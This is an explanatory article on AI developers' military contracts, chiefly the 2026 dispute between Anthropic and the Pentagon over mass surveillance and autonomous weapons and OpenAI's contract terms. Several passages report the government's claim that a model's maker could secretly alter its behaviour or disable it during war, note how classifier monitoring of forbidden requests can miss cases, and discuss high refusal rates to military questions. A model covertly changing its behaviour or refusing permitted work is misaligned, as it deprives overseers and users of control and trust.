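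These principles did not clearly forbid another Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of such software is to find objects in video, and that any injury results from a later human decision. An employee could have answered that the Pentagon was buying the software to find people to attack. Google's managers were left to decide which reading of "principal purpose" applied.

### What Google's departure taught the Pentagon

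Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also won contracts. The Pentagon was well placed to replace Google because the company was only one of several subcontractors. The main contractor was ECS Federal, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*, which drew on Reuters reporting. More than 100 companies had also attended an industry event for the project.

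Even so, the Pentagon had learned that a supplier might withdraw for reasons unrelated to price or performance. Google's managers wanted the business, but its employees had skills that competitors would pay for, so the managers had reason to take their threat to quit seriously. Conventional arms makers seldom face this problem, because people who object to weapons are unlikely to work there.

The obvious precaution against losing a supplier was to buy from several companies and make sure that each could be replaced. This was feasible in 2018, when the software recognised a limited set of objects and a competitor could train a replacement on the same footage. It is harder with frontier models, because few companies make them and staff build their procedures around the behaviour of a particular model. Google had also given about nine months' notice before leaving Maven. By 2026, when Maven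 relied on Claude, the Pentagon had more to lose from a sudden departure.

### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

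OpenAI said it wanted rules that were clearer and easier to remember. Another reason was its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools to protect open-source software. In a statement carried by Verdict, a spokesperson said it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

The old wording arguably barred an army officer from using ChatGPT to schedule truck repairs. The new wording plainly allowed this but still forbade using it to design a missile. Other uses were harder to judge, such as summarising intelligence reports that commanders would use to choose targets. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from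 the command systems around it.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to legality. She pointed out that much military activity is lawful and that language models make errors that could kill civilians. Her warning anticipated the dispute over "all lawful purposes" two years later. But OpenAI's old ban may have had little effect. In 2023 the company had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that American military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

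In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and sensors, to improve defences against hostile drones. OpenAI presented this as protecting soldiers, so it could argue that the work was consistent with the rule against harming others. Its revised usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited developing or using weapons, and they required OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence work. The approval requirement let the company decide case by case, and outsiders could not see how it decided.

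### Anthropic makes exceptions for governments

Anthropic kept stricter general rules but made exceptions for particular customers. In June 2024 it announced that it could adjust its usage policy for selected government agencies, taking account of each agency's mission and legal authority. Its main example was using Claude to lawfully analyze foreign intelligence, for instance to uncover a foreign influence campaign or to warn of an attack early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

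Anthropic said these customers would remain subject to its other restrictions, which covered disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. An intelligence agency could ask Claude to translate and summarise a foreign general's messages, but not to help design a weapon to use against him. This approach relied heavily on Anthropic's judgement about each agency.

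Permission to use Claude was of little value to an intelligence agency until the model could run on classified systems. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services made Claude available inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited for data classified up to secret. Anthropic therefore did not need to get its own classified service accredited.

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It said these models refused less often when handling classified information. By then Anthropic had changed both its contracts and its models for the government, so its later objections were to particular uses, not to military work in general.

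### Google removes its weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included its promises about weapons and surveillance. The new principles referred to human oversight, due diligence and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They argued that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to make AI that protects people and supports national security.

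The argument for this position is that a company that refuses military work does not prevent it, as Project Maven had shown, but leaves it to other companies and loses influence over how it is done. The argument against it is that a company has more influence when it has publicly promised not to do certain things, because employees and customers can tell when it breaks the promise. It is hard to tell whether a particular contract breaches a general commitment to international law. The 2018 wording was vague about some cases, but it clearly ruled out building a weapon.

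OpenAI had dropped its ban on military customers but kept its ban on weapons, while Google had dropped its ban on weapons. Anthropic had gone furthest in putting a model on classified networks, but its published rules were still the most specific of the three.

### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced that it had chosen Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it use frontier models. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that each contract was worth up to $200 million. The companies would develop workflows built on AI agents for unspecified national security missions. Doug Matty, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that using commercially available products would speed up adoption.

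Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon could spend without changing the agreement. The government commits itself to pay only when it obligates money, which means setting aside funds for specific work. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling, at the start of OpenAI's agreement, which it had already announced in June. If it had ordered nothing more, it would not have owed OpenAI the other $198 million.

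The ceilings added up to $800 million, but the Pentagon had not promised to spend that much. A ceiling also does not give the government priority in the queue. The Pentagon would need a separate clause or a rated order for that.

Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year prototype "other transaction." Congress created this type of agreement so that agencies could buy experimental technology without following most of the usual procurement rules. The two sides have more freedom to negotiate terms, including limits on use. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often award a larger production contract without a new competition, so a small first order may be worth more to a developer than its initial payment.

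In theory, choosing four developers also reduced the risk of depending on one company, which Google's departure from Maven had exposed. But the four were not interchangeable, because Claude was already on classified networks and a competitor would need time to be deployed on them.

Anthropic could tailor its terms to each government customer, so its published rules only partly show what it prohibited under the July agreement. Those rules still banned domestic surveillance and the design or use of weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a narrower account, saying that the company's contracts with the Pentagon had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

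The two accounts differ considerably. A ban on using Claude for any weapon would rule out helping an officer plan an air strike, while a ban on fully autonomous weapons would allow it as long as people chose the targets. According to Amodei, the Pentagon signed an agreement in July 2025 that allowed most military uses but excluded these two uses, and the agreement broke down early in 2026 when the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes".

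## The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, January to March 2026

In the autumn of 2025, a few months after the July agreement, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

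Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic filed in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on emails between the two sides, internal Pentagon memos and sworn statements. The court treated most of the facts as undisputed, but some rest on statements by Anthropic employees that the government did not contest. Press reports from the time often relied on unnamed sources.

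The order also helps explain why Anthropic's published rules looked stricter than the limits Amodei described. Military customers had a separate usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That policy had always prohibited the two uses that Anthropic still wanted to exclude. The prohibitions were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither monitor nor control Claude on government systems.

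### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a rule for every supplier. In an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". As Defense One (2026) explained, AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force, rather than a stricter one of its own.

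Hegseth also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," he wrote. Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable, so Hegseth had rejected much of its reasoning before the talks ended.

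In a published letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the strategy for forcing AI companies to renegotiate their contracts. But officials had already made the demand of Anthropic in the autumn, before the strategy. The strategy probably made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now break a rule that applied to every other developer.

### The negotiations

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, negotiated for the Pentagon. He and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

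The talks went badly from the start. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael asked Amodei in early December what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

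Michael later said he had tried other scenarios as well. Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm, but he wanted a general rule. In remarks carried by SecurityWeek, he said he "can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Anthropic disputes parts of his account, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a customer who needs an exception has to ask the company to grant it, so Michael's complaint had some basis even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession.

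In January, after weeks of silence, Michael emailed to ask for Anthropic's "revised POV". On 15 January Amodei explained the limits in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. In a 15 February email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei replied that some of Anthropic's intent had perhaps been lost in the exchanges over legal language.

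Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". He later told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had leaked details of the talks, in his view to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump. Michael's own financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to The Next Web. This doesn't show that he acted for financial reasons, especially since the rule he was enforcing came from Hegseth and applied to xAI too.

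### Claude and the Venezuela operation

News organisations reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that US forces had used Claude in their January operation in Venezuela. The court's account of the facts does not mention Venezuela. It describes an Anthropic executive asking a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, but does not name the executive or the operation, so it does not establish that this was the Venezuela raid.

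Michael treated the incident as evidence that Anthropic might interfere in wartime. He wrote that, during operations, the company's leaders had questioned a use that their existing contract clearly permitted. The evidence is weak. The court could not tell whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, the law or something else, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Asking about a use is very different from blocking it, though a commander could still dislike a supplier asking questions during an operation.

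### The ultimatum

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on Tuesday 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or compromised.

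At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, though it is doubtful that this would be legal.

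By Thursday the Pentagon seemed to be moving away from invoking the Act. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that the Pentagon would end its partnership with Anthropic and designate the company a supply-chain risk if it had not agreed by 5:01 p.m. on Friday. The Associated Press noted that he did not mention compelling the company. The Pentagon also made what *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) called its "best and final" offer. Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

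That day Amodei publicly refused the demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept it. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if necessary, and that Claude would remain available in the meantime on the terms Anthropic had proposed. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* that the company said it was not walking away from the talks. Michael publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

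Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, told CNBC on Friday that he mostly trusted Anthropic, and he questioned the Pentagon's threats. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), he suggested that OpenAI and most of the industry shared Anthropic's limits. Lawmakers from both parties also expressed concern. Hours after Altman's interview, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

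### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

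A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred those companies from buying access to Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

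Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law that gave him this power. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that a designation could apply only to the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and that contractors could keep using it for everything else. Anthropic also said it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the negotiations.

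Civilian agencies obeyed at once. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The armed forces could not switch so quickly. Within hours of the announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Duffy in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

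The formal paperwork followed the announcements. On 2 March Michael finished a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael gave several reasons:

- Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had claimed a right to approve operational decisions.
- It had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.
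- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations.

He added that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from most of that claim.

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, both dated the day before. One relied on Section 3252, a power to keep suppliers out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, which contains a separate power to exclude suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the government had never before applied the supply-chain-risk label to an American company.

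The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 5 March, that the letter affected Claude only when customers used it directly in Pentagon contracts. A government lawyer later agreed in court that contractors would not lose military work for using Claude elsewhere. Any contractor that dropped Claude altogether because of Hegseth's post therefore did more than the formal designation required.

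Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By then the Pentagon had formally declared Anthropic a threat to its systems, and the two sides did not reach an agreement.

### Why "all lawful purposes" did not settle the dispute

Amodei's public statement defined one of the two limits fairly clearly, describing fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". That definition would still allow a drone that flew itself but waited for a soldier to approve each target. The surveillance limit was less exact. Amodei opposed "mass domestic surveillance" and supported lawful foreign intelligence, but he did not say how many people an agency could monitor before its surveillance became "mass".

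Defense officials told reporters that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of deploying autonomous weapons quickly, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). The two sides still disagreed because the law allowed some of what Anthropic wanted to forbid, so "all lawful purposes" would have allowed it too.

Amodei's example was the commercial data that companies collect on where people go, which websites they visit and whom they associate with. The government can buy this data without a warrant. Suppose an agency buys location records for a million phones, without the owners' names. An analyst can find an owner's home and workplace from where the phone is every night and every weekday, and can usually then identify the owner. At one hour per phone, identifying the owners and working out what they did all week would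 take about 500 years of full-time work. An AI system could do it quickly enough to make the purchase worthwhile, and the agency would need no new legal authority.

Michael's account suggests that the Pentagon understood this. Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system", he said, according to another SecurityWeek article. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had proposed deleting a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data", according to Coinlive. He regarded the clause as a core protection against mass surveillance. The memo gives only one side's account, and Amodei later apologised for its tone, but it agrees with Michael on what the two sides were arguing about.

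The Pentagon had a reasonable worry too. An officer who searches public posts for threats against a military base will also collect information about many Americans who have threatened nobody. A broadly worded ban could make that officer's lawyers hesitate, and Anthropic would have a say in what the ban meant.

Autonomous weapons raised a similar problem. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's rules on them, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that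 then chooses its own targets. Anthropic's limit would have kept Claude out of such a weapon.

A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If so, Anthropic's limit would have prevented nothing that the Pentagon was doing in February 2026. But the directive is Pentagon policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June, Trump's national security memorandum called for an update that could radically change how the United States uses AI in war, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the revision and asked, among other things, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego 2026). If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful purposes" in February,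 the new directive could have widened the permitted uses of Claude without anyone needing to ask the company.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that the government, rather than individual companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to an unnamed person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He made the same point in later public remarks, as did Hegseth in his post. Americans elect the president and Congress, Congress decides what the armed forces may do, and courts can stop them when they break the law. If Amodei, whom nobody elected, could add his own restrictions, so could the head of every other software company, and what the military could lawfully do would depend on whose products it had bought. A company with the opposite politics could refuse to let its model help enforce an arms embargo or plan a humanitarian mission.

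This would matter most during an operation. Missiles can arrive within minutes, and officers cannot spend those minutes asking a company's lawyers whether an exception applies. "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," Michael said on a podcast, according to Gairola's *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off remotely, but officers are supposed to respect their contracts, and Anthropic could decline to provide the next version of Claude if it disliked how they had used the last one. Claude was also hard to replace, and removing it could take months, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026).

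Michael's scenarios of Chinese missiles and drone swarms suggest another reason. A swarm may contain more targets than people can approve one at a time. If China let its weapons fire on their own while American weapons needed human approval, the Americans could lose before they had finished choosing targets. On this view, Chinese developers could hardly impose such a requirement on their own armed forces, so Anthropic's limits would restrain only one side. Hegseth, whose strategy rests on the same fear, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

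These arguments explain why a military would want no restrictions in a permanent contract for a system it could not replace, but they are less convincing for the contract the Pentagon had. Anthropic had a two-year prototype agreement, so Michael did not need to predict 20 years of military uses. The Pentagon knew about both limits when it signed, and it had used Claude for months without identifying a mission that either one had blocked. If officials had no plans for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons in the near future, they could have accepted the limits for the rest of the term while they brought in other suppliers.

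The Pentagon could reply that conceding to one developer would have invited demands from the others. That is a fair reason to end a contract, but it does not by itself explain why the government needed to ban Anthropic from all federal work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine vital. But he thought frontier models made too many mistakes to choose targets without a person checking. An analyst may notice when Claude misreads a document, but a weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may fire before anyone can notice. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on making models more reliable, but he said it had not accepted.

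According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. The Pentagon therefore does not have to rely on the developer's judgment of how reliable a model is. A general might well argue that professional weapons testers should decide whether a weapon is ready. Anthropic said that it knew its models' weaknesses from training them, and that it would not knowingly sell a product for a job at which it expected the product to fail. This is a good reason for a temporary limit, but if a future model passed tests that both sides trusted, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the limit.

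The surveillance limit depends more on a political judgement. Amodei argued that mass surveillance was legal in some cases only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. A privacy rule written when people had to read records one by one offers much less protection when a machine can read them all. He noted that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged privacy concerns about buying such records, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed it.

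Congress knew about these purchases and had not banned them, so Michael could argue that Anthropic wanted a contract to impose limits that privacy advocates had failed to get from Congress. But a contract, unlike a law, would only have kept Anthropic from doing the work itself. The Pentagon could still have bought the data and analysed it with another company's model.

Anthropic's simplest argument is that a seller may choose what it sells and on what terms, and the government may then buy elsewhere. Amodei told Michael that he would respect a decision to use another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help with the switch. The court wrote in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude.

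A supplier's freedom to set terms is harder to defend once its customer depends on the product. By February 2026 military staff were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and withdrawing it abruptly could have put people in danger. To avoid this, Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude for as long as the transition required. The two limits would have stayed in force during that time, but the Pentagon could have continued its existing uses of the model.

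### Threatening to compel Anthropic and to ban it

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory". Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk meant that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act meant that the country could not do without it. Hegseth presented these as alternatives, but that does little to resolve the contradiction, because whether Claude was dangerous did not depend on which threat he carried out.

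A better reply is that depending on an uncooperative supplier is dangerous. Suppose one company makes a valve that every Navy submarine needs, and its owner says he will not sell valves for certain missions. The Navy worries about him because his valves are essential. It could force him to deliver them, or it could endure a difficult few months while it replaced them. Either would free it from his control. The six-month phase-out fits this explanation, since the Pentagon needed Claude immediately but wanted to end that dependence soon.

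This explains the threats if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude or restrict its use. But Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. If the Navy suspected the owner of putting hidden flaws in his valves, it would be foolish to force him to make more. If the government seriously expected Anthropic to tamper with Claude, it would have had the same reason not to compel the company to supply it.

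The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude to reflect its moral views regardless of what the contract allowed. If they were right, the revised draft that Michael had sent could not have made Claude safe to use. The Pentagon might defend his email of 4 March by saying that a company which had agreed to its terms would no longer have a motive for sabotage, but its own side's argument undermines that defence.

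The government's announcements of 27 February included elements of both threats. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same post, said it would continue to serve the military for up to six months. Trump had just threatened to prosecute the company if it did not help. Anthropic had already offered to keep supplying Claude during a transition, so the government did not have to test whether it could force the company to do so.

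## The contracts other developers signed, and the rules proposed for them

The Pentagon had been asking OpenAI for the same freedom it wanted from Anthropic. On 9 February 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum, OpenAI announced that military staff would get ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for "all lawful uses". OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment.

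GenAI.mil is only for unclassified work. Claude was the only model authorised for classified operations, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*, so a break with Anthropic would leave the Pentagon without a model for them. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to provide one, in a deal that Altman called "definitely rushed".

### OpenAI's original terms

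The next day OpenAI published parts of the contract and three "red lines". Its technology was not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract wording is looser than the red lines, because its main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and most of the exceptions depend on what the law or the Pentagon's own rules already forbid.

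The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On the contract's wording alone, a commander who satisfied Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons, could therefore let OpenAI's model choose a weapon's targets. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a person's approval.

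The original surveillance clause required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But the Pentagon already had to obey those laws, and Amodei objected that they let agencies buy Americans' location records without a warrant. An agency that followed its own procedures when analysing such records could argue that its monitoring was constrained.

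OpenAI says a later change in law or policy could not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive to require less human control, its lawyers could argue that the contract now permitted more uses of OpenAI's model. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point. The question became practical in June, when Trump's memorandum called for the directive to be updated.

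### The surveillance amendment

Critics quickly noticed the gap on purchased data, and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

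The amendment opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", so the government might argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could reasonably reply that buying personal data is often legal, so the amendment's second sentence would achieve very little if the ban covered only illegal acts.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are a bigger weakness. An analyst looking for a foreign spy in Washington could have the model search the purchased location records of 100,000 phones, most of them belonging to Americans. The model would go through the Americans' movements, but the analyst could say that the search was aimed at one foreigner and that it covered the Americans only incidentally.

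OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but the two sentences it quoted from the contract don't include that assurance. If "intelligence agencies" has its usual meaning, the assurance also wouldn't cover intelligence officers who work for ordinary military commands. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions.

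Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the new wording was agreed but not yet signed on 3 March. In September an OpenAI spokesman said the three red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement". He did not quote the March wording, and the full contract is still not public.

### How OpenAI's terms compare with Anthropic's

| Issue | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms | Main basis of OpenAI's protection |
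|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, with a clause on bulk acquisition and analysis of data | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Contract for purchased data, existing law for much of the rest |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, even where the law allows them | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Law and Pentagon policy, plus cloud-only deployment |
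| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None that existing rules reserve for a person | Law and Pentagon policy |
| Detecting a breach | No ability to monitor use on government systems | OpenAI runs classifiers and has cleared staff involved | Technical controls and staff |

Of the two companies, Anthropic wanted the stronger promise on weapons. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. That claim had some merit on enforcement, because OpenAI runs the safety software itself and so has some chance of noticing and blocking a forbidden request, a chance Anthropic did not have.

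But classifiers are poorly suited to some of these limits. A request to work out where a phone's owner lives looks much the same whether the owner is American or Russian. The classifier would need information about whose phone it was, and perhaps why the analyst wanted the address. OpenAI's cleared engineers could supply some of that context, but they might not be free to pass it on, because someone with a security clearance cannot simply tell uncleared executives about a classified operation.

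Cloud-only deployment is a stronger barrier. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an "edge device", meaning a computer on or near the weapon, and the contract does not provide for this. But a drone could still send images to a data centre and receive a choice of target, as long as it kept its radio link. Relying on that link would make such a weapon slower and easier to jam, but not impossible.

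It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted the March amendment. According to Amodei's leaked memo, officials wanted Anthropic to delete its clause on bulk data near the end of their talks, and at about the same time they agreed to written limits on purchased data with OpenAI. They may have thought the word "intentionally" made those limits loose enough, or they may simply have trusted OpenAI more. OpenAI also had more leverage after the public backlash, because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and could not easily risk losing another. The published evidence doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

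OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also opposed the supply-chain-risk designation. Anthropic might still have rejected the terms, since what the weapons clause allowed would have depended on Pentagon policy.

### The request for fewer refusals

The papers released in September include a contract version labelled P00003, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. Its definition of "OpenAI Mission Models" contains the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test and refine these models for "national security problem sets".

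Some details count against the claim by OpenAI and the Pentagon that this was only a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to version P00003. But a draft and a final text can carry the same number, so the signed page doesn't prove which wording OpenAI accepted. An unredacted copy of the 27 February version would probably settle the matter.

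Even if OpenAI did agree to the phrase, its meaning is vague, because the published passage neither sets a refusal rate nor lists the requests the model should answer. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted a model that would discuss explosives and enemy positions with soldiers. It had a practical reason to ask for one, because the public version of GPT-5.2 had refused nearly all the military questions in the test by FitzGerald and colleagues.

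OpenAI had said on 28 February that it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. A model could meet that description and still refuse far less often than the public version of ChatGPT. Khlaaf also objected to companies setting guardrails for war, which she regards as a state's obligation. Michael agrees that companies should not decide this, although he was worried about strict safeguards and she was worried about weak ones.

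### What the four original contracts contained

The same lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer relationship than an ordinary software sale involves. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions and the threats it faced. The companies would advise it on AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and take part in simulated crises.

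All four also agreed to forecast the risks of "near-term frontier AI models or features", so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". The Pentagon had therefore arranged to learn about upcoming models well before the government set up a programme to use them early. Khlaaf saw a conflict of interest in relying on companies to assess their own products and wanted independent assessments.

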